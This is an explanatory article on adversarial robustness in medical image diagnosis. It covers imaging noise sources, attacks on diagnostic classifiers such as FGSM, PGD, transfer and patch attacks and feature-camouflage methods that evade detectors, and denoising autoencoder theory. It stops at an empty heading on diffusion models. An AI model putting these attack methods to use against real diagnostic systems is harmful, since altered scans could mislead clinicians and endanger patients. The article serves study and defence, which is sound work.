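# Denoising autoencoders and adversarial robustness in medical image diagnosis

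## Diagnostic classifiers, image noise and adversarial changes

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that assigns a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a digitised tissue slide, to one or more disease categories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets using labelled images. Both corruption and adversarial perturbations can make a classifier give a wrong output. Corruption is damage that nobody designed to deceive the model, such as scanner noise, blur or compression. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker computes to cause an error. Researchers have tried to counter both with denoising autoencoders, which are networks trained to output the clean image when given a corrupted copy. How well this works depends considerably on the kind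 of change and on what the attacker knows.

### From pixels to a finding

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers. In an 8-bit image, each pixel has one of 256 grey levels, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is a step of 1/255. The simplest kind of classifier, logistic regression, multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A deep network does much more arithmetic but ends similarly. Its last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each category, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) set out to defend COVID-Net, a chest X-ray model with three categories: COVID-19, pneumonia and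 no disease.

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The attacks described below increase the same loss.

To turn a classifier's probability into a yes-or-no answer, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system reports disease. A common default is 0.5. *Evaluating JPEG2000 compression effects on prediction accuracy and storage efficiency* (Ji, Yook and colleagues, 2026) uses it to turn a map of tumour probabilities into a tumour outline. But 0.5 is not necessarily the right threshold for a clinic. A lower one catches more disease but raises more false alarms.

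Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show pneumonia, with these (invented) results:

| | Pneumonia present | Pneumonia absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier flags the image | 90 true positives | 45 false positives |
| Classifier clears the image | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Accuracy, the share of all images it gets right, is 94.5%. This figure can mislead because a program that cleared every image would still score 90% while missing every patient with pneumonia.

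### Where image noise comes from

X-ray machines and CT scanners, which combine X-ray measurements from many angles into a cross-section, measure how many photons get through the body. Photons arrive at random, so if a detector element receives N on average, the count varies by about √N, and the noise is relatively larger when N is small. *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data* (Kiss, Biguri and colleagues, 2025) explains that this quantum noise, in a reconstructed CT image, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of detected photons. Radiation is harmful, so clinicians try to use as little as they can, which makes the images noisier. The low-dose scans in that study used 3 watts of tube power and the clean ones used 90, at the same voltage and exposure time, so the low-dose scans had a thirtieth of the photons and roughly 5.5 times the noise.

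The square-root rule fails at very low doses because the detector's electronics add noise that does not shrink with the photon count. *Obese patient imaging*, a comparison of CT detectors, found that measured noise followed the rule closely above a dose index of about 2 milligray and departed from it below that, though less so with newer detectors that count individual photons. CT software also takes a logarithm of the measured signal, which amplifies noise where few photons get through and can leave streaks across the image between dense regions such as bones. At 5% of the standard dose, according to *Feasibility of AI-Denoised Ultra-Low-Dose CT*, the grain can hide low-contrast structures regardless of later processing. A denoiser can only guess at detail the scanner never recorded.

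MRI detects faint radio signals from the body rather than X-rays. Ayde, Vornehm and colleagues (2024) explain in *MRI at low field* that its noise comes from the receiving coil, the preamplifier and the patient's tissue. The signal-to-noise ratio improves with larger image elements, which blur detail, or with the square root of measuring time. Averaging four repeats of a scan therefore halves the noise but takes four times as long, which gives the patient more time to move. Weaker magnets are cheaper but produce a lower signal-to-noise ratio. In one heart-imaging comparison that Ayde and colleagues reproduce, the ratio in blood was 63 at 1.5 tesla and 15 at 0.55 tesla with the same sampling pattern.

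An MRI scanner records two components, each with noise that averages to zero, but the image usually shows their combined magnitude, which can never be negative. The expected reading is therefore always higher than the true signal (*Rician Likelihood Loss for Quantitative MRI With Self‐Supervised Deep Learning* gives the formula). The gap is widest where the signal is weak, so dark tissue looks brighter than it is. Averaging more magnitude images does not correct this.

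The main nuisance in ultrasound is speckle, a grainy texture that appears when echoes from many tiny structures, too close together for the machine to separate, reinforce one another in some places and cancel in others. Speckle is multiplicative, meaning that it scales with local brightness. *Impact of Simulated Artifacts on the Classification Performance of Apical Views*, which tested a heart-ultrasound classifier, models it as the image plus the image times random noise. With a noise level of 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 fluctuates by about 20 and a pixel of brightness 20 by about 2. Speckle can obscure the edge of a lesion. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid deep learning framework for real‐time speckle reduction and image enhancement*, point out that simple averaging and quieter electronics are not enough to suppress it. They also note that some methods use speckle to characterise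 tissue, so removing it can discard useful information.

In digitised pathology, most image defects arise before the slide is scanned. Laboratory staff cut tissue into thin sections, stain them, mount them on glass and scan them. Cutting leaves folds, mounting traps air bubbles, and people write on slides with pens. Of the artefacts catalogued in *GrandQC* (Weng, Seper and colleagues, 2024), only out-of-focus areas arise during digitisation, and even those can result from poor cutting or staining. *Machine learning methods for histopathological image analysis* describes how colour also varies with the manufacturer, batch and age of the stain and with the scanner's model and settings. Weng and colleagues report that algorithms "often fail silently" on such slides. A model with a fixed list of categories normally cannot output "unknown", so it assigns a diagnosis even to a blurred patch.

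Image compression can also make models less accurate. A slide at high magnification can take up to 48 megabytes per square millimetre of tissue, and hospitals usually store slides in compressed formats that discard fine detail. Ji and colleagues trained four models to outline lung tumours on undamaged images and tested them on compressed ones. At a tenfold compression setting, their best model's overlap with the pathologists' outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.824 to 0.811. Another model, with a different architecture, fell from 0.821 to 0.767 at fifteenfold compression and to 0.546 at eightyfold. Earlier studies they cite found that pathologists reading stomach and breast biopsies lost no significant accuracy at twentyfold compression or more. The tissues and tasks differ, but an image good enough for a pathologist may not be good enough for a model.

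### Adversarial perturbations and their budget

An adversarial perturbation differs from scanner noise in that an attacker chooses it, pixel by pixel. In the notation of *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), f is a classifier and x is an image with correct label y. A perturbation δ is adversarial if f(x + δ) differs from y and the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

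The meaning of the budget ε depends on how distance is measured. Under the L-infinity measure, ε caps the change to any single pixel, while under the L2 measure it caps the square root of the sum of all squared changes. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L-infinity budget of 2/255 lets every pixel move by two grey levels. Changing every pixel by that much gives an L2 distance of about 1.76. An L2 budget of 1.76 would also let an attacker turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Either budget is an imperfect stand-in for the requirement that a radiologist would read the original and altered images the same way.

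The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, spends an L-infinity budget in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one number per pixel, which gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to lower the loss, while FGSM keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise it. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, so nearly every pixel changes by the full ε, up or down.

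Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. In logistic regression the score is a weighted sum, and FGSM moves each pixel in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong answer. With n pixels and weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε shifts the sum by ε·m·n. For the 224-by-224 image, a change of one grey level, which no one could see, shifts the sum by about 197 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

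For logistic regression FGSM finds the worst change the budget allows. For a deep network it need not, because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the starting image, and a single large step may overshoot. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM turned out to underestimate worst-case vulnerability for this reason researchers mostly prefer projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

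xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is a step size, usually much smaller than ε, and Π is the projection that brings the image back within the budget if a step has left it. Under an L-infinity budget the projection is just clipping. A pixel that starts at grey level 100 with a budget of four levels may go anywhere from 96 to 104; if a step takes it to 105, the projection sets it back to 104. Because PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, a pixel that began by getting brighter can turn round and get darker, which FGSM has no means of doing. A targeted version lowers the loss for a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, such as "no disease".

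PGD usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, and careful testers run it several times. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, and they acknowledge that PGD may miss isolated points with higher loss. PGD can therefore show that a model is vulnerable but cannot prove that it is robust.

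### What the attacker knows

Both formulas use the gradient, and computing it directly requires access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by how much access the attacker has.

In the white-box case, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can run FGSM or PGD as written. Few real attackers would know this much, but NIST studies the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

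In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target. They might know its architecture but not its parameters, or have images similar to its training data. That can be enough for a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a surrogate (their own model for the same task), computes the perturbation on it and uses that perturbation against the target. Kansal and colleagues built their surrogate from VGG-19, a standard image network whose architecture differs from COVID-Net's, and trained it on chest X-rays in the same three categories.

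With no knowledge of the model's insides, the black-box case, an attacker may still be able to submit images and read the answers. If the answers include probabilities, the attacker can alter the image slightly, watch how the probabilities move and estimate the gradient from the differences. If they include only the final label, slower methods feel their way along the boundary between two categories. NIST reports that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Where even queries are impossible, transfer remains. Dong and colleagues call that the no-box case and consider it, along with the black-box case, closest to how diagnostic systems operate in practice. (They also use "gray-box" more narrowly than NIST does, for an attacker who had full access while building a perturbation generator and no longer needs it.)

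Attacks also differ in whether they account for a defence. In a static attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier alone and ignores anything placed in front of it, such as a denoising autoencoder. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the classifier and the defence together. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats withstanding adaptive attacks as the standard that any claimed defence has to meet.

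### Average case and worst case

A test on noisy scans measures the average loss under random noise n, E[L(θ, x + n, y)]. A test under attack measures the average loss under the most damaging change δ within the budget for each image, E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)]. The share of correct answers is called accuracy under corruption in the first test and robust accuracy in the second. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered images.

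An adversarial change can affect a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the weights in the earlier weighted sum over 50,176 pixels have the same size. If each pixel moves by one grey level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.9 times the weight. If an attacker chooses the directions, the sum shifts by 197 times the weight, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. Deep networks do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but it explains why a model can cope with visible grain and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

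Robustness to adversarial attack does not guarantee good performance on poor scans. A worst-case result covers only changes within the attack budget, such as a few grey levels per pixel, and heavy CT noise or a different batch of stain can alter pixels by far more.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave networks that read handwritten digits little or no protection against adversarial attack. A network with ordinary training misread 89.4% of FGSM images. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. A network trained on FGSM images misread 17.9%.

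## How easily diagnostic classifiers are misled

In the weighted sum of logistic regression, changes that an attacker designs add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel. A worked example shows how much this can matter for a diagnosis. Take a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, a classifier whose weights are all either +0.001 or −0.001, and a perturbation budget of 4/255. If the attacker makes every change push the score up, the total shift is

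50,176 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.79

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the pixel count:

√50,176 × 0.001 × 4/255 = 224 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.0035

The attacker's change is 224 times as effective as the random one, which would match it only if all 50,176 coin tosses came out the right way. If the score starts at −0.4, a 40% probability of disease, the random change leaves the probability at 40%, while the attacker's change raises it to about 60%, past the default threshold.

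The ratio depends on how many pixels the classifier uses, not on the budget or the size of the weights. If only 100 pixels carried any weight, the ratio would be 10, and for an image of 448 by 448 pixels it would be 448. Unequal weights lower it somewhat. If they followed a bell curve, the ratio for the smaller image would be about 179. Random noise does not undo an attack for the same reason. Adding four levels of grain to the attacked image typically moves the score by another 0.0035, far too little to cancel 0.79.

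This attack would not change a confident classifier's diagnosis, since a score of 3, or 95%, would fall only to 2.21, or 90%. A change of one grey level per pixel would bring a score of 3 down to zero only if the average weight were about 0.015, fifteen times the value in the example. However, experiments on medical images found real diagnostic networks that behave as if their weights were at least that large.

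### The first attacks on diagnostic models

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built three classifiers modelled on the best of the time. One detected diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photographs of the back of the eye, one detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, pretrained on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. They then attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD and an L-infinity limit of 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the transfer attack, they computed the perturbation on a second network of the same design. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

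| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| White-box PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transferred PGD | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under the white-box attack, the classifiers misclassified every image, with an average confidence of 100% in the wrong answer. The patch attack used a visible square that an attacker can paste onto any image. As a control, Finlayson and colleagues pasted in patches made from the real image that the model had most confidently assigned to the target category. These reduced accuracy much less, so the adversarial patches worked mainly because of their design, not because they covered part of the image. A follow-up article in *Science* in 2019 warned doctors about such attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic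 Models by Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes that article as written from a healthcare viewpoint rather than a technical one.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested how small a successful perturbation could be. They used the same three tasks and the same kind of network, with white-box attacks. At a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy to zero on the eye and chest images and to 0.4% on the skin images. Even single-step FGSM reduced it to 1.2% on the eye images and 1.9% on the chest X-rays, though only to 30% on the skin images. On chest X-rays, PGD needed only 0.3/255 to reduce accuracy to 0.6%. An ordinary 8-bit file cannot hold a change that small, because rounding would restore the original grey level. The attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software.

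Shi, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Robust convolutional neural networks against adversarial attacks on medical images*, tested whether specialists could notice such changes. They showed them 100 pairs of images, half of them identical and half made up of an original and its attacked copy. When the attack could change pixels by at most one grey level, the specialists spotted 4% of the altered chest X-rays and 19% of the altered eye photographs. At two levels, they spotted 92% of each. Unlike these specialists, a clinician reading a scan would have no original to compare it with, so a two-level change might well go unnoticed in practice.

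### Detecting the attacks

More encouragingly, Ma and colleagues also found that a simple detector could separate attacked images from clean ones. The detector used only each image's features, which are the numbers that the network's second-last layer produces and from which the last layer computes the scores. Its AUC was above 98% for every attack and every dataset. (AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%.) A detector trained only on FGSM images also detected PGD images, with an AUC of 100%. On everyday photographs, comparable detectors often had an AUC below 80% against some of the same attacks.

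Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, worked out why ordinary attacks stand out. Take a classifier with two categories, 0 and 1, and an attacker who wants the answer 1. Let zᵢ be one of the features, wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ the weights that connect it to the two logits, and p₁ the probability that the classifier gives to category 1. The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the feature is

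(1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

The first factor is always positive and the second is fixed once training ends, so every step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction. The first factor shrinks as p₁ approaches 1, but PGD uses only the sign of the pixel gradient, so its steps stay the same size. The feature can go well past the range of real category 1 images, and the detector picks up this deviation.

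An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it. Yao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the features of clean images at each layer of the network, then added a term to the attack's loss that favours features typical of clean images in the target category. With only small perturbations, the resulting images fooled the classifier and a range of leading detectors, on both 2D images and 3D scans. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the first version of this work, appeared less than eighteen months after Ma and colleagues reported that detection was easy, a result that depended on static attacks, which do not adapt to the detector.

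### Whether medical images are especially vulnerable

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs, and Dong and colleagues list several other papers that make the same claim. The original comparison is weak. Ma and colleagues compared the perturbation of 1/255 in their own tests with one of more than 8/255 for everyday photographs, which they took from an earlier study of targeted attacks. Their own attacks could succeed by causing any wrong answer, which is easier than causing a chosen one.

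Two fairer comparisons support the claim to some extent. Shi and colleagues picked two categories from CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs, to match the two categories of their chest X-rays (normal and abnormal). They resized both sets to 224 by 224 pixels and trained networks to nearly the same clean accuracy. Under the same PGD attack, accuracy fell further on the X-rays. Some of this difference may come from the resizing. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them sevenfold makes them smooth, and the same group found that smoothing an image makes a network harder to attack. Yao and colleagues used an attack that ignored the diagnosis and pushed a network's features as high or as low as possible. Features from eye photographs and chest X-rays moved further than features from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

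Other experiments found medical classifiers that were much harder to fool. Li and Liu (2023), in *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning*, report that FGSM cut a classifier's accuracy on CT images without COVID-19 from 80% to 0%, but this took an epsilon of 0.9. At 0.1 the classifier still got 32 of the 40 test images right, the same as with no attack, and at 0.3 it got 30. Li and Liu say the change is visible at 0.3, so the fall to 0% is not evidence about invisible changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.9 would nearly destroy the scan. The gap between this result and the 1/255 of Ma and colleagues is so wide that it probably reflects how the two groups scaled the pixels or implemented the attack, rather than CT images being harder to attack.

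*Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* reports similarly uneven results from other studies. In one lung-screening study, FGSM reduced accuracy by 36%, while a single-pixel attack reduced it by only 2–3%. In a mammogram study, FGSM reduced accuracy by up to 30%, but it changed the images so much that a radiologist would have noticed something wrong. Their structural similarity to the originals fell below 0.2, on a measure where identical images score 1.

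Researchers have proposed several causes for the vulnerability, and Ma and colleagues mainly blame oversized networks. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and they argue that it has far more capacity than a two-category diagnosis needs. When they plotted the loss around individual medical images, it rose much more steeply than around everyday photographs. However, they did not test the explanation directly by training a smaller network on the same medical task. There is also some evidence against it. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison of 18 ImageNet models in which the deeper models of each family were slightly more robust than the shallower ones. Those models had a harder task than two-category diagnosis, so the finding weakens the explanation without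 ruling it out.

Ma and colleagues suggest texture as the second cause. In some medical images, large areas of biological texture affect the classifier's output even when they are unrelated to the disease, which gives an attacker more pixels to manipulate. They concede that texture is only part of the explanation, because everyday photographs can have complex textures too.

Shi and colleagues attribute the classifiers' vulnerability to noisy features, meaning image information that is irrelevant to the diagnosis but that a network may learn to use and an attack can then amplify. Dong and colleagues summarise another account, which holds that some of these fragile features are useful for prediction. To test their own explanation, Shi and colleagues smoothed the training and test images with a Gaussian filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. The networks then kept more of their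 accuracy under attack, and the attack changed their features less.

They also built the cleaning into the network. After each convolutional layer, an added step subtracts each feature's average over the current batch of images and sets negative results to zero, then repeats both operations using averages within each image. On chest X-rays, a white-box attack of one grey level left the ordinary network with 0% accuracy and the modified one with 45.7%. On eye photographs, the modified network kept 28.9%. These results fit the noisy-features account but do not establish it, because smoothing makes a network less sensitive to all fine detail, not only noise, and that alone could explain the improvement.

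### How far attacks carry between models

An attacker without access to a hospital's classifier needs a perturbation that transfers from another model. In Finlayson and colleagues' experiments, the transferred attack was nearly as damaging as the white-box one on eye images but left 37.9% accuracy on skin images. Shi and colleagues computed perturbations of two grey levels on ResNet-101 and used them against ResNet-50, a shallower version of the same network. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 55.0% on chest X-rays and from 85.2% to 40.7% on eye photographs.

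Both of these tests made the attack easier because the two networks were closely related and shared their training data. Bortsova and colleagues point out that every earlier transfer study on medical images had assumed shared training data, although a hospital's classifier may have been trained on private images. In tests on eye photographs, chest X-rays and lymph-node slides, they found that attacks transferred considerably less well when the networks had different training data, and less well still when their architectures also differed. But when both networks started from the same ImageNet-pretrained parameters, attacks could transfer much better, even between architectures. Since most medical classifiers start this way, they advise developers of security-critical systems not to rely only on standard pretrained networks and public data.

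In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted four ImageNet networks to skin and eye images and also found that standard attacks, including PGD, transferred poorly between networks with very different structures. Their own method did better by confining the perturbation to the lesion and disrupting the features that matter most to the diagnosis. Against two-category models, however, its average success rate was 89.0% on eye images but only 37.4% on skin images.

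In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and budget. Four of their seven networks were convolutional, which scan an image with small filters, and three were vision transformers, which compare patches from across the image. Attacks transferred between different convolutional networks succeeded 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the pair, while those transferred between transformers succeeded 91% to 93% of the time.

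Curl and colleagues also measured how much each attack changed the image, using structural similarity, signal-to-noise ratio, and L2 distance. None of these correlated more than weakly with the attack's success (0.17 at most, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Between convolutional networks, the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the perturbation budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. They conclude that a success rate alone is a poor measure of risk, which is reasonable because it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the attack.

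Their figures are hard to apply to a working diagnostic system, however. The networks were trained on ImageNet and not on the medical images, and the success rate counted every image that a network got wrong after the attack. A network that has never learned to diagnose will get most images wrong even without an attack, which may be why the success rate was so high and hardly changed with the budget. Curl and colleagues also tested transfer only within each network family, so they have no results for attacks computed on a convolutional network and used against a transformer, or the reverse.

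## How a denoising autoencoder works

A denoising autoencoder (DAE) learns from examples to restore damaged images. Training it requires clean images but no diagnoses, because researchers can damage the images themselves and use the originals as the correct answers.

### Training step by step

One training step goes as follows. (From here on, y stands for a corrupted image, not for a label.)

1. Take a clean image x from the training set.
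2. Corrupt it to get y. A common choice is Gaussian noise, y = x + n, where the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ².
3. Pass y through the encoder f, the first half of the network, to get an internal representation h = f(y).
4. Pass h through the decoder g, the second half, to get a restored image r(y) = g(h).
5. Compute the loss ‖r(y) − x‖², which is the squared difference between the restored and the clean image, added up over all pixels. Adjust the parameters of both halves slightly to reduce it.

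The network receives only the corrupted image y, but the loss compares its output with the clean image x. Each time an image is reused in training, it gets a new random corruption, so the network cannot memorise one pattern of noise.

Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) proposed the denoising autoencoder in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. They set randomly chosen pixels to zero and trained the network to restore them. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) also used Gaussian noise and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which turns random pixels black or white, in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*. They credit LeCun (1987) and Gallinari, LeCun and others (1987), who had already trained very similar networks to recall stored patterns from damaged copies.

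In both papers, Vincent and colleagues wanted to learn features for a classifier rather than to clean images, so after training they kept the encoder, discarded the decoder, and trained further encoders on top of the first. In the 2008 experiments, they compared three-layer networks that started from DAEs with networks that started from plain autoencoders. On handwritten digits printed over patches of other pictures, the DAE version misclassified 16.7% and the plain version 23.0%. The DAE version had the lower error on seven of the eight tasks, though on one by only 0.01 percentage points.

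### Why the corruption matters

A plain autoencoder has the same two halves but receives the clean image and minimises ‖r(x) − x‖². It can reduce this loss to zero by copying its input, without learning anything about images. The traditional remedy is a bottleneck, where h contains fewer numbers than the image, so the encoder has to compress. If all the layers are linear, the result is essentially principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

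A DAE that returns its noisy input y unchanged removes none of the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, the average squared error is 10², or 100, per pixel. To reduce this error, the DAE has to use the way pixels depend on one another. For example, a bright dot in an otherwise even region is probably noise, while a bright line that continues across many pixels is probably the edge of a rib.

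A DAE therefore does not need a bottleneck. In most of the 2008 tasks, the best networks had a first hidden layer of around 2,000 units, although the images had only 784 pixels.

### Convolutions, skip connections and predicted noise

Those early networks connected every pixel to every number in the next layer. For a 224-by-224 image and 2,000 hidden numbers, the first layer would need about 100 million weights. Most image denoisers use convolutional layers instead. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, over the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. The filter uses the same nine weights at every position, so if it responds to an edge in one corner, it responds to the same edge anywhere in the image. After two such layers, each output depends on a 5-by-5 patch of pixels, and outputs of deeper layers depend on larger patches.

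*U-Net* (2015) is a widely used design, originally built to outline structures in biomedical images. Its contracting half repeats two 3-by-3 convolutions followed by a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. Each pooling step halves the width and height, and the network then doubles the number of filters. The other half reverses this to restore high resolution. To turn the network into a denoiser, a designer has the last layer output a brightness for each pixel instead of a category.

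Pooling loses the exact position of fine detail, which the decoder cannot recover from the smallest layer alone. U-Net solves this with skip connections, which copy the encoder's output at each resolution to the matching stage of the decoder. The decoder can then combine information from the deep layers about what a region contains with information from the copied outputs about where its edges are.

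Skip connections would defeat the purpose of a plain autoencoder, because the image could pass straight across them. In a denoiser, they carry the noise across too, so the decoder still has to separate the noise from the image. The middle of a U-Net is also less of a bottleneck than its small height and width suggest. With padding at the borders, four pooling steps shrink a 224-by-224 image to 14 by 14, but with 1,024 filters at that depth, the layer holds 200,704 numbers, four times the number of pixels in the image.

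Many denoisers predict the noise instead of the image. The network outputs an estimate n̂(y), and subtracting it gives the restored image, r(y) = y − n̂(y). Since y = x + n, the two errors have the same size:

r(y) − x = y − n̂(y) − x = n − n̂(y)

The best possible result is therefore the same, but the task is often easier to learn. When there is little noise, the network needs to output only a small correction instead of reproducing the whole anatomy. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) links this to residual networks such as ResNet, in which each block of layers learns a correction to its input.

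### The best output is an average

Noise destroys information, so many different clean images could have produced the same y. Let m be their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. For any output z that the network might choose, the expected squared error is

E[‖z − x‖² | y] = ‖z − m‖² + E[‖x − m‖² | y]

The second term does not depend on z, and the first is zero only when z = m. The best denoiser under squared error therefore outputs the average of the clean images compatible with y.

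That average may not look like any real image. Suppose a pixel lies near an edge and its clean value is either 100 or 200, with equal probability. If the noisy value is 150, the best output is also 150, a value the clean pixel never has. Its expected squared error is 2,500, while choosing 100 or 200 would give 5,000. Along an edge whose position is uncertain, this averaging turns a sharp step into a gradual ramp. Milanfar and Delbracio say this is why such denoisers blur detail, especially at high noise levels.

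### Moving towards more typical images

For Gaussian noise, a formula connects the best denoiser to the probability of images. Let p_σ(y) be the density of noisy images, which is high for the kinds of noisy image that turn up often and low for those that rarely do. Then the best denoiser satisfies

r(y) − y = σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

The left side is the change that the denoiser makes to an image. The gradient on the right, which statisticians call the score, points in the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The denoiser therefore moves an image towards more typical images, and the weight on that direction, σ², is greater for a denoiser trained for noisier images.

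The proof is short, and *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) sets it out. The density of noisy images adds up the contributions of all clean images:

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(y|x) p(x) dx

Here p(y|x) is the bell curve of the noise, proportional to exp(−‖y − x‖²/2σ²). Differentiating it with respect to y brings down a factor of (x − y)/σ², so

σ² ∇p_σ(y) = ∫ (x − y) p(y|x) p(x) dx

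Dividing both sides by p_σ(y) turns the left side into σ² ∇ log p_σ(y). The right side becomes the average of x − y over the clean images x compatible with y. This average equals m − y, where m is the best denoiser's output.

This result is usually called Tweedie's formula. According to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024), Robbins credited it in 1956 to the statistician Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa published it independently in 1961.

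Suppose a pixel's clean values follow a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the noise also has standard deviation 10, and the observed value is 140. Variances add, so noisy values have mean 100 and variance 200. The gradient of their log density at 140 is −(140 − 100)/200, or −0.2. Multiplying by the noise variance, σ² = 100, gives a correction of −20, so the best denoiser restores 140 to 120. The correction covers half the distance to the mean because the clean values and the noise have equal variance. An observed value of 110 would move only to 105, because values closer to the mean get smaller corrections.

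The restored value of 120 is correct on average over all the pixels that read 140, but their clean values vary around it with a standard deviation of about 7. If a pixel's clean value is 140, its noisy readings average 140 but its restored values average 120. A denoiser can therefore fade or erase a small lesion by pulling its unusual pixel values towards typical ones.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, derived a version of the formula for DAEs with very little noise:

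r(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y) + terms that shrink faster than σ²

The formula uses the density p of clean images instead of noisy ones, so it shows that a DAE learns about the clean images themselves, but it is an approximation that is accurate only when the noise is small. For the pixel above, the gradient of the clean log density at 140 is −40/100, or −0.4, and the formula would restore 140 to 100 instead of 120. With a noise standard deviation of 1, it gives a change of −0.400, close to the exact answer of −0.396. Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013) point out in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* that DAEs in practice gave their best results with large noise, where the approximation does not hold. Their theory covers almost any kind of corruption, and in it the network learns a probability distribution over clean images rather than a single output.

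### From denoising to diffusion models

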